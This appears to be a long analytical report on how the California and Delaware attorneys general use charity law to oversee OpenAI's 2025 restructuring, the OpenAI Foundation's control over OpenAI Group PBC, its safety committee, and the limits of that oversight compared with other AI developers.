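# State attorneys general as overseers of AI safety: the California and Delaware conditions on OpenAI

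## Attorneys general, charities and OpenAI's structure

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a restructuring of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In return OpenAI accepted conditions on how its nonprofit parent controls the business and how directors make safety decisions. Both officials used centuries-old powers over charities rather than a law about artificial intelligence. Those powers applied because OpenAI began as a charity and still has one at the top of its corporate structure. By December 2026 Delaware had issued a subpoena and California had sued OpenAI.

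Two documents set out the conditions. One is a 27 October 2025 memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), Rob Bonta (the California memorandum). The other is the Statement of No Objection that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the next day, with a list of commitments from OpenAI (the Delaware statement). What either document can do for safety depends on fairly ordinary charity and company law, and on the unusual way OpenAI has combined a charity with a company.

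### Why charities have a public supervisor

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, a different official from the US Attorney General. The office's duties include representing the state in court, bringing consumer protection cases and supervising charities. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general.

Charities need a supervisor because hardly anyone else is in a position to sue them. If a woman leaves money in trust for her niece and the trustee spends it on a boat, the niece has standing, meaning the right to bring that particular claim before a court. If the woman instead leaves the money to help cancer patients, no individual patient has a right to any of it, and a court will not usually hear a patient's complaint that it was misspent. A charity also has no shareholders with their own money at stake to watch the directors.

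The attorney general fills that gap by acting for the beneficiaries as a group. The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits everyone. Its beneficiaries are therefore "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Attorney General Jennings represents them under Delaware law.

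An attorney general who sues a charity's directors will often accuse them of breaching their fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a person who manages something on behalf of others. A charity's directors owe this duty to its purpose and beneficiaries. The duty has two main parts, loyalty and care. For example, directors deciding whether to release an AI model would breach the duty of loyalty if they approved the release because it would raise the value of their own shares. They would breach the duty of care if they failed to read the test results or to ask about anything that looked wrong.

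Neither duty sets a limit on acceptable risk. Courts generally leave a decision alone if the directors were honest, informed and free of conflicts, even when it turns out badly. An attorney general therefore has a weak case if the only complaint is that the directors were too optimistic about a model, but a much stronger one if there is proof that they never looked at the tests or had a financial stake in the outcome.

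### Whom directors serve

Directors of an ordinary company run it for the benefit of its shareholders. They can spend money on safety, and often should, but they must be able to explain how the spending serves the company and its owners in the long run. A nonprofit corporation has no owners, and its directors serve the purpose in its charter. It may earn a surplus of any size, but it may not pay it to the people who control the corporation.

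A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders, who expect a return. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this in warmer terms, saying that a public benefit corporation must advance its mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders. "Balance" describes the directors' duty more accurately, and the duty is not very demanding. A board can weigh the mission against revenue, favor revenue, and still have fulfilled it.

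Attorneys general are the main regulators of nonprofits but have no comparable role over public benefit corporations. If a public benefit corporation grossly disregarded its mission, only its shareholders would have recourse, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans.

In California law, a "public benefit corporation" is a kind of charity. In the California memorandum, the term refers once to the charities whose assets the attorney general protects, and then repeatedly to OpenAI's for-profit business. Bonta's supervisory power over charities does not extend to a for-profit company merely because it has the same label.

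### OpenAI from nonprofit to Foundation

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. For its first few years, it was a single charity that did research, with a board responsible for carrying out its mission.

In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give. Under an unusual cap on profits, investors could earn up to a set multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap was meant to direct most of the money to the public if AGI produced an enormous fortune. The nonprofit's ordinary share of the equity was small, about 2% according to 2023 reporting. But according to Not For Private Gain, it also had management control of the subsidiary, and OpenAI had reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology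 that excluded AGI. While this structure lasted, an attorney general who supervised the charity also indirectly supervised the people who ran the company.

OpenAI came to see the caps as an obstacle to raising capital. In a passage quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the company argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many such companies. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would hold shares and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Under that plan the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their authority over the company that builds the models, while keeping it over the nonprofit, which would have become a very rich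 grant-maker.

OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, after what the Delaware Department of Justice called "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the revised transaction, the recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group), with the same mission and no profit caps. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through special shares called Class N stock. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can halt the release of a model. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, whereas they usually balance it against other interests.

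Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan and a "significant downgrade" from the control the nonprofit had before. Both judgements seem right. Before 2025 the charity ran the business. Now it chooses the people who run the business and keeps a say over safety. The attorneys general's authority runs through the charity, so they have less oversight of everything else. In exchange, they gained specific written promises that OpenAI must keep in addition to its general duties.

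### Who owns OpenAI Group and who sits on the boards

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, which Fortune valued at around $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The right to appoint directors comes with the Class N stock and doesn't depend on the size of a shareholder's stake, so the Foundation could own a much smaller share and still choose the board.

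The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It is hard to judge whether all this was a fair price for giving up the profits above the caps, because OpenAI has not published the full terms of the warrant or the details of the old caps. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it was not, and that a transaction at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarises his post.

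The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. At the end of the year its tax filing showed about $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report that appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its assets make it the largest charity in the United States, but practically all of its wealth consists of claims on the company whose safety it oversees. If the Safety and Security Committee holds back a profitable model, the Foundation's endowment may suffer. Not For Private Gain worry in particular about the warrant, which pays only if the company grows very fast and so gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed. The directors' duty is to the mission and not to the endowment, so they would be entitled to accept the loss. But a conventional endowment of bonds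 and index funds would not give them this incentive to avoid it.

The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group share most of their directors. In October 2025 the Foundation's directors were Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. All except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

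Three people have joined since. David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted their appointment as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021. He sits on the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee but, like Kolter, is only an observer on OpenAI Group's board. Unless one of the 2025 directors has since given up a seat, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

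OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". But the nine people who sit on both boards have to keep track of which role they are acting in. As Foundation directors they owe their loyalty to the mission, while as directors of OpenAI Group they must balance it against investors' interests, except on safety and security. The Foundation's main power over the company is to appoint and remove its directors, so these nine can appoint and remove themselves. If they came to put the company first, Not For Private Gain argues, that power would be "effectively meaningless".

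### Two states and one charity

Two attorneys general are involved because the Foundation and OpenAI Group are incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. Delaware law therefore defines what their directors owe and to whom. California supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state, and the Foundation operates and holds charitable assets there.

The two claims overlap more than they compete. The California memorandum applies Delaware law to the directors' duties of loyalty and care, but disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A California judge could therefore have to decide what Delaware requires of a charity's directors. In practice, OpenAI had to satisfy two offices in 2025, either of which could have challenged the transaction in court.

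This is an unusual way for a government to influence an AI developer. California and Delaware supervise the charity that controls OpenAI Group. Neither state owns shares in the company, which would let it vote and collect dividends, and the conditions do not require OpenAI to get a licence from either state before it releases a model. A licensing authority could forbid the release of any model that failed its tests, and would normally hold every developer to the same standard. The two states apply the charity's own mission, in words that OpenAI chose, and their usual remedy is a lawsuit. In principle, their oversight could be broad. Not For Private Gain think an attorney general could step in if the Foundation kept directors at OpenAI Group who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. But no state official sits on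 that committee or votes on releases.

Bonta said in a statement to Fortune that the concessions ensure "safety will be prioritized", but within days CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the deal was full of holes. Better drafting would not fully solve the problem, because charity law grew up around misspent bequests and trustees who helped themselves, wrongs that a court can often put right afterwards by ordering someone to repay the money. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", which in his view neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce to an acceptable level. A court could not repair such a loss, so to help against this risk the two attorneys general would have to learn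 of a bad decision before it took effect and have the legal power to do something about it.

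## The legal powers and which AI developers they reach

California statutes set out much of the attorney general's authority over charities, while the Delaware attorney general's authority rests mainly on court decisions. Both bodies of law developed around schools, hospitals and family foundations, and some parts fit an AI developer much better than others.

### California's power to investigate

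The Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act) begins at section 12580 of California's Government Code. It makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. These powers add to the ones the office already had under judge-made common law.

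The act applies to the Foundation through section 12582.1 of the California Government Code, which covers out-of-state charities "doing business or holding property" in California. OpenAI's nonprofit registered to do business in the state in January 2016 and joined the attorney general's charity registry in 2017, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*. In that petition, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders asked Bonta in April 2025 to intervene. OpenAI has since signed the California memorandum, which gives the nonprofit as an example of an out-of-state charity under the act, so it would now struggle to argue that the act does not apply.

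Section 12588 is the most useful part for AI safety. It lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes in its articles, and make people testify under oath and produce documents even if they do not work for the charity. Because the Foundation pursues its mission largely through OpenAI Group, Bonta has a good argument that he may ask the company's researchers which tests they ran on a model, and ask the Safety and Security Committee what it did with the results.

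The California Attorney General does not need to wait for a complaint, although his office accepts them, including anonymous ones, so a worried OpenAI employee could submit one. But the office's 2017 *Guide for Charities* estimates that an audit takes between six months and a few years, and OpenAI can release several models in that time. The office also keeps its findings confidential unless it brings a formal enforcement action. If an investigation ends without one, the public does not learn from it whether the charity's safety practices were good.

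If a charity refuses to hand over records, the office can impose penalties and suspend its registration. A suspended charity may not do anything that requires registration, including fundraising, operating or holding assets in California. The fundraising ban would be the worst consequence for most charities, but it would have little effect on the Foundation. Suspension is still a serious threat in theory, because the Foundation has its headquarters in California and could not operate or hold assets there.

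The California attorney general's office had about 135,000 charities on its registry in 2017, with combined assets of almost $905 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would be nearly a fifth of that. The lawyers and auditors in the office's Charitable Trusts Section mostly look for misspent donations, excessive salaries and self-dealing. They would probably need outside experts to judge whether OpenAI had tested a model properly.

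### Notice of major transactions

Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code also requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' notice before disposing of all or substantially all of its assets. The charity does not have to give notice if the transaction is a regular part of its activities.

The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold at 75% of the charity's assets, by either book value or market value. A charity with $100 million would have to report the sale of an $80 million building, but not of a $50 million one. Selling the more expensive building in parts would not avoid the rule, because the attorney general treats related transactions as one. The notice must state all material facts, including any opposition the charity expects.

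A charity that only has to give notice of a deal does not need the attorney general's approval, but he has 20 days to examine the deal and, if necessary, go to court. California does require approval for some transactions. A charity formed there cannot become a business corporation without the attorney general's written approval, and he will require it to transfer all its charitable assets to another charity.

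The rules for nonprofit hospitals are the strictest. The attorney general can refuse a sale or attach conditions, such as keeping an emergency room open, based partly on whether the sale would be in the public interest. A similar power over AI developers would have let Bonta reject OpenAI's restructuring simply because he thought it was bad for the public. But the hospital rules cover only health facilities, as OpenAI's lawyers pointed out in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

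Even the 20-day rule may not bind the Foundation. The *Guide for Charities* describes it as a rule for corporations formed in California, and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners thought the rule applied and that OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer of its staff, research and computing resources to the new for-profit. OpenAI replied that it had announced the change publicly and reported it to the attorney general. But the report it cited was an annual registration form from November 2020, some 20 months after the change and too late for the attorney general to examine the transfer in advance.

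The California memorandum largely avoids this problem, because OpenAI agreed in it to give 21 days' notice of several kinds of corporate change. But an attorney general will never get advance notice of a dangerous model through rules about asset transfers, because the Foundation transfers no assets when OpenAI Group releases a model.

### Assets and purposes

Under California law, a charity's assets are permanently committed to charitable purposes. The directors of a nonprofit school cannot vote, even unanimously, to turn it into a hotel and keep the proceeds. Bonta's office was relying on this rule by December 2024, when deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin told OpenAI in a letter that its own articles "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to its charitable purpose, and asked how it planned to transfer them (The Markup, 2025).

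OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the nonprofit's charitable assets were. The San Francisco Foundation and the other petitioners counted among them the nonprofit's early research, its staff and operations, and the organizational design that had produced GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that the assets were principally the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit. The nonprofit had received part of that stake in 2019 in exchange for the property it handed over, at a price based on an independent valuation, so in OpenAI's view nobody had diverted anything. OpenAI also noted that it was still litigating whether Elon Musk's early donations had created an enforceable charitable trust.

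OpenAI's definition would give an attorney general little authority over safety. He could insist on a fair price for the nonprofit's shares, but a reckless release that doubled the share price would not harm the value of those shares. In *An Open Letter*, the Not For Private Gain coalition was more concerned with control, and asked the attorneys general to preserve the nonprofit's authority over the company to protect the mission.

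The Supervision Act supports this broader approach because it covers a charity's compliance with its articles as well as its assets. The Foundation's directors could make it richer and still fail in its mission, so an attorney general who wants to challenge a safety decision will do better to rely on the Foundation's purpose than on the value of its property.

### Delaware's power to represent beneficiaries

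Delaware's attorney general has a "long-standing common law responsibility" to protect the beneficiaries of charities, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026). The court hears most of the state's disputes about companies and trusts. The Marks case gives an idea of the attorney general's usual work. After the foundation's only director died, his widow gave away about $80,000 of its money without authority. She later asked the court to backdate her election as director to cover the gifts. The attorney general's office accepted her as a director but opposed the backdating, and the magistrate recommended that the court refuse it.

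An older case about control of a charity established who may sue. Howard Hughes founded a medical research institute in 1953 and made himself its trustee, with full power to run it. He died in 1976 without naming a successor. Two years later, the institute's executive committee rewrote its charter to give itself the trustee's powers. Delaware's attorney general and an administrator of Hughes's estate jointly went to court over who should run it.

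In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the administrator from the case because only the attorney general can sue to enforce charitable trusts. The judge reasoned that if any possible beneficiary could sue, the charity might face endless litigation. The court restated the rule five years later in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*.

The Hughes case is a helpful precedent for Jennings. The institute accepted that the attorney general could ensure the proper administration of a Delaware charity, and the dispute was about who governed the institute rather than about missing money. Jennings would have good grounds to act if people took control of the OpenAI Foundation without the right to do so, even if they took no money.

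The Marks decision cites a different case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), for her duty to protect beneficiaries. In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court also held that directors of a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. But it judged them by the standards of corporate law, which are less strict than the rules for trustees.

### Which state's law governs

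With two attorneys general involved, the Foundation's directors could face two sets of rules. Courts try to avoid this through the internal affairs doctrine, under which only one state, normally the state of incorporation, regulates a corporation's inner workings. For the Foundation, that state is Delaware. The California Court of Appeal (2003) explained the doctrine in a case about the insurer State Farm.

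The choice between California and Delaware law can affect the outcome of a case. California presumes that a transaction is bad for a charity if one of the charity's directors has a material financial interest in it, unless the board first takes specific steps to ensure that the transaction is fair. A Foundation director who stood to profit from a deal with OpenAI Group would face that presumption under California law, whereas a court applying Delaware law would use that state's tests of loyalty.

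California's courts do not always follow the internal affairs doctrine. They have followed it on matters such as dividends, but not when important state interests were at stake, such as honest securities markets or protecting residents from harmful conduct, as the law firm Orrick explained in *California Court of Appeal Rejects Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2012). The article discusses *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which an executive said that an out-of-state corporation had forced him out for complaining about possible wrongdoing. The California Court of Appeal applied California law to his claim.

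The San Francisco Foundation and the other petitioners relied on *Lidow*. They accepted that Delaware law governs the nonprofit's bylaws and board meetings, but argued that the charitable trust over its assets is a separate matter. They said California has a closer connection to that trust because OpenAI has always had its headquarters and built up its assets there. The *Guide for Charities* partly supports them, suggesting that California's corporate law may apply to an out-of-state charity, particularly one with little connection to its home state, if vital California interests are at stake.

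OpenAI chose not to argue the point. In a footnote to its response, its lawyers wrote that questions about Bonta's authority and the choice between the two states' laws were "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both offices. OpenAI did not concede the point either, and it would have had a reasonable case. *Lidow* was about the dismissal of an executive, whereas the duties of directors are among the main matters the doctrine covers. Delaware was also reviewing the restructuring, so the Foundation had a supervisor in its home state. The *Guide for Charities* lists protecting assets meant for Californians as one of California's interests, but Californians are only about one in 200 of the people the Foundation is supposed to benefit.

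The petitioners have the better argument on investigations. The Supervision Act expressly covers out-of-state charities, and Bonta can ask to see documents without interfering with how the board governs the Foundation. OpenAI has the better argument on the standard for judging directors, and the California memorandum supports it by applying Delaware law to directors' duties. It is still uncertain whether California could apply its own rules to matters the memorandum does not mention, such as the presumption against self-dealing.

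### Why the powers weaken below the Foundation

Attorneys general do not supervise OpenAI Group as they do the Foundation. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute leaves that mainly to shareholders.

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law also requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. Directors satisfy this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. They owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. OpenAI Group's directors therefore owe no such duty to "all of humanity," even though it may be the Foundation's beneficiary.

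Section 367 allows only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares to sue over the balancing duty. At the value of the October 2025 recapitalization, a 2% stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $10 billion. If a company's shares trade on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A stock market listing would therefore lower OpenAI's minimum to $2 million, but the plaintiffs would still be investors, who might well want OpenAI to take more risks.

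Under section 366, a public benefit corporation must also send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not send one to the attorney general. California has taken a similar approach to the for-profit benefit corporations formed under its own law. According to the *Guide for Charities*, they are accountable to their shareholders and must make certain information public, but they do not come under the same oversight as charities.

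The attorney general can best reach OpenAI Group through the Foundation, which owns far more than 2% of the company and can replace its board. If OpenAI Group released a model with serious known flaws because a competitor was about to release its own, Jennings could not sue the company's directors for balancing profit and mission badly. She would have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their own duties, for example by ignoring the flaws when they could have stopped the release.

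The overlap between the two boards helps here, because directors who sit on both would find it hard to claim that nobody had told them about the flaws. But a case about what the Foundation's directors knew and failed to do would still be slower and harder than a direct case against the company.

Delaware's attorney general has one direct power over companies of every kind. Under section 284 of the General Corporation Law, she can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers". The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen quoted this provision when it urged her to act against OpenAI's nonprofit and move its assets to an independent charity. In a letter to California's attorney general, the group noted that he can ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit under sections 6510 and 6511 of the state's Corporations Code.

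In principle, Jennings could use section 284 to seek revocation of OpenAI Group's charter. But revocation would end the company's legal existence, and a judge would want extraordinary evidence before doing that to one of the world's most valuable businesses. The Foundation's endowment would also lose value. Revocation is far too severe a response to a safety problem that engineers could fix in two weeks.

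### Other AI developers

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that there was nothing unusual about a charity controlling a company, and cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that develops the Firefox browser. But it is very unusual among the largest AI developers, since no charity controls Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

Anthropic comes closest. It is a public benefit corporation, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board. The company filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of that board majority. The trust's power has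 no end date but can be amended.

Attorneys general supervise charitable trusts, but a trust need not be charitable, so the name of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't establish that they supervise it. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it had set up a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law, meaning a trust that pursues a goal instead of holding property for particular people. The company and sufficiently large groups of its shareholders can enforce the trust.

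An attorney general could argue that a trust meant to make AI benefit humanity is charitable in substance. California's courts, for example, define charitable purposes broadly enough to include anything "beneficial to the community". Anthropic could reply that the trustees help govern a profit-making business and have to take its investors' interests into account. The argument appears untested, and Anthropic's reply seems stronger. Even an attorney general who won would gain a say only over how the trustees use their power to choose directors, with no direct authority over the company's decisions about its models.

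Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. An attorney general will supervise any charity that receives it, but according to Fortune the founders can give the shares away without losing their 50.1% vote, so the charities would have very little control over the company.

xAI, Musk's AI company, offers even less to work with. In its 2025 response to the petition, OpenAI described xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation with its headquarters in Texas and no charitable mission. CNBC reported that August that xAI had in fact given up its public benefit status in May 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit company. California and Delaware have no charity through which to reach it.

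The same is true of Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary business corporations. Both have their headquarters in California, but the Supervision Act does not apply to a business merely because of its address. If either company funds a charitable foundation, an attorney general can check how the foundation uses its money, but cannot use that power to question the company's decisions about AI.

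Attorneys general can still sue any of these developers under more general laws, such as those on consumer protection. But charity law gives them a special role at OpenAI because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, not because its models are more dangerous than anyone else's. OpenAI complained to Bonta that many potential investors had turned it down because of its unusual structure, and warned that companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI. It had an interest in saying so, since it was asking him to let it change that structure. But its competitors do escape this form of oversight, and anyone founding an AI company today can avoid it by not making the company a charity.

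## How the two offices reviewed the restructuring and bargained

Both attorneys general began their reviews without waiting for OpenAI to ask for approval. In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control of its business from the nonprofit to a for-profit company, and Jennings opened a review on 9 October. Bonta's office may have started earlier. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said it had investigated for a year and a half, which would put the start in spring 2024, before the plan became public, though he may have been rounding up.

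### Opening the reviews

Jennings began by retaining independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The nonprofit was going to exchange unusual rights over a fast-growing company for shares, and a state charity lawyer can't easily tell whether such a deal is fairly priced.

Bonta's office began with a letter to OpenAI on 6 December 2024, in which deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin asked about the restructuring plan, the transfer of assets and their value, and requested answers by 8 January. CalMatters (2025) later asked whether OpenAI had met the deadline, but a spokesperson declined to comment on an ongoing investigation. Both offices kept most of the review private, so outsiders had to follow it through press reports, court filings and OpenAI's announcements.

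Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing the company in federal court in California and had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the restructuring while the case went on. On 30 December 2024 Jennings, who was not a party to the case, filed a friend-of-the-court brief in which she disclosed that she was investigating the restructuring, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported. Musk and his fellow plaintiffs welcomed the investigation but told the judge that it came too late and could not protect their interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

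Musk and Shivon Zilis, another plaintiff, also asked Bonta's office for relator status, which would have given them permission to sue on the public's behalf. The office refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025, which OpenAI's lawyers filed with the court the next day in *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to Tong's Reuters article *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest.

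The refusal was sensible. Musk owned a competing AI company, and in February he and other investors had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. By refusing Musk, Bonta kept control of the public's claim, including the power to settle it. But doing nothing would have been risky. In *Emergency pod*, an interview about the Musk case, the nonprofit law specialist Rose Chan Loui said a judge who thought an attorney general was holding back for political reasons could appoint someone else to represent the public.

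### The December 2024 plan and its opponents

On 27 December 2024, three weeks after Lamerdin's letter, OpenAI published its plan to hand control of the business to a new public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this would leave the nonprofit with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI had not committed the new company to the nonprofit's mission.

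OpenAI planned the restructuring to secure tens of billions of dollars that the Japanese investor SoftBank had promised on condition that OpenAI become a for-profit corporation, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. In January 2025 the press put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation, but only 9% at the valuation it was then seeking from investors.

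Opponents agreed that the attorneys general should stop the plan, but they disagreed about what should replace it. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which the leaders of more than 50 other organizations signed, asked Bonta on 9 April to sue for a court order halting the restructuring and requiring a full accounting of the nonprofit's assets. The petitioners thought those assets were worth at least the $97.4 billion Musk had offered and should go to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

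The petitioners had in mind the nonprofit health insurers and hospitals that became businesses in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California, for example, gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after it moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary. Public Citizen also wanted a payment to an independent nonprofit. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, estimated in October 2024 that control of OpenAI was by itself worth at least $30 billion, as much as the whole stake the press reported three months later.

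The Not For Private Gain coalition cared more about who would control AGI. More than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed its open letter of 17 April (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signers argued that nonprofit control was so important to OpenAI's charitable purpose that giving it up would be beyond the corporation's legal powers (*ultra vires*). They also warned Bonta and Jennings that the plan would undermine their offices' ability to protect the public.

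The two proposals would have affected AI safety very differently. Under the Blue Cross model, new charities would have received a fortune in stock but had no more say over the release of an AI model than the two California foundations had over health insurance premiums. Bonta and Jennings could keep their oversight of OpenAI's decisions only if a charity kept some control over the company, even though this meant leaving the charity's wealth tied up in it.

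### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman told employees that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general (Fortune, 2025).

Jennings and Bonta deserve some of the credit, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to change course. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was already considering special voting powers for the nonprofit in February, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover after Musk's bid. Such powers can protect a company's existing leadership from unhappy shareholders just as well as they can protect a charity's mission. Keeping the nonprofit in control may therefore have been a smaller concession by OpenAI's leaders than it seemed.

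OpenAI's lawyers answered the San Francisco Foundation's petition ten days later, in a letter to Bonta on 15 May. By then they could say that the petitioners wanted him to block "a restructuring that is not being contemplated". They also argued that no one needed to value the nonprofit's control of the company, because the nonprofit was keeping it. They said Musk's bid was a sham and the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of OpenAI's competitors.

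The lawyers also used the letter to promote OpenAI to California, describing its work with the state's universities and nonprofits and a new commission to advise on its charitable work. OpenAI had named the commission's members on 15 April, six days after the petition. They included Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment, a large health foundation. Ross's successor there had signed the petition.

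The May announcement left most of the terms open. In its follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) said the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but needed more detail. Others still wanted a complete separation. In July, CalMatters (2025) published a commentary urging the attorneys general to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to a fully independent nonprofit. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked them to reject a proposed $100 billion stake for the existing nonprofit.

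Jennings spent another five months on the new plan after May, when she could have closed her review and claimed a victory. Her office listed three aims: the safety mission must come before the company's financial interests, the nonprofit must keep control, and the nonprofit must get fair treatment, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

### What each side could threaten

Either attorney general could have sued to stop the transaction, and a lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI badly even if the state lost. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta in May that its recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes." They meant this as a reason to let the restructuring go ahead, but it also showed him how much damage a delay could do. By September, about $19 billion of funding depended on the restructuring, and *‘Catastrophic’ Stakes* (Ticong, 2025) described OpenAI's executives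 as "on edge".

Carrying out this threat could have damaged the charity that the attorneys general were trying to protect, because the nonprofit's stake would have lost value if investors had walked away. OpenAI could reasonably doubt that the attorneys general would let that happen.

OpenAI could also threaten to contest California's jurisdiction, an argument its lawyers had held back in May, or to leave the state. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving if California put regulatory obstacles in the way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move.

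In a post on X on 28 October, Altman wrote that he had talked with Bonta two weeks earlier and had made clear that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California if Bonta sued. If his dates are right, they spoke at about the time OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction. The Journal's report and Altman's post could both be accurate, since executives can discuss a move that their chief executive then rules out. But Bonta had presumably read the news coverage in September and knew what the state would lose if OpenAI left, even without a threat from Altman.

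Moving OpenAI's headquarters from California to Texas would have been a poor legal defense because it would not have affected Jennings's authority over a Delaware charity. The main harm from a move would have been economic. The California Attorney General agreed to wording in the memorandum that credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and an annual economic impact of over a billion dollars in the state.

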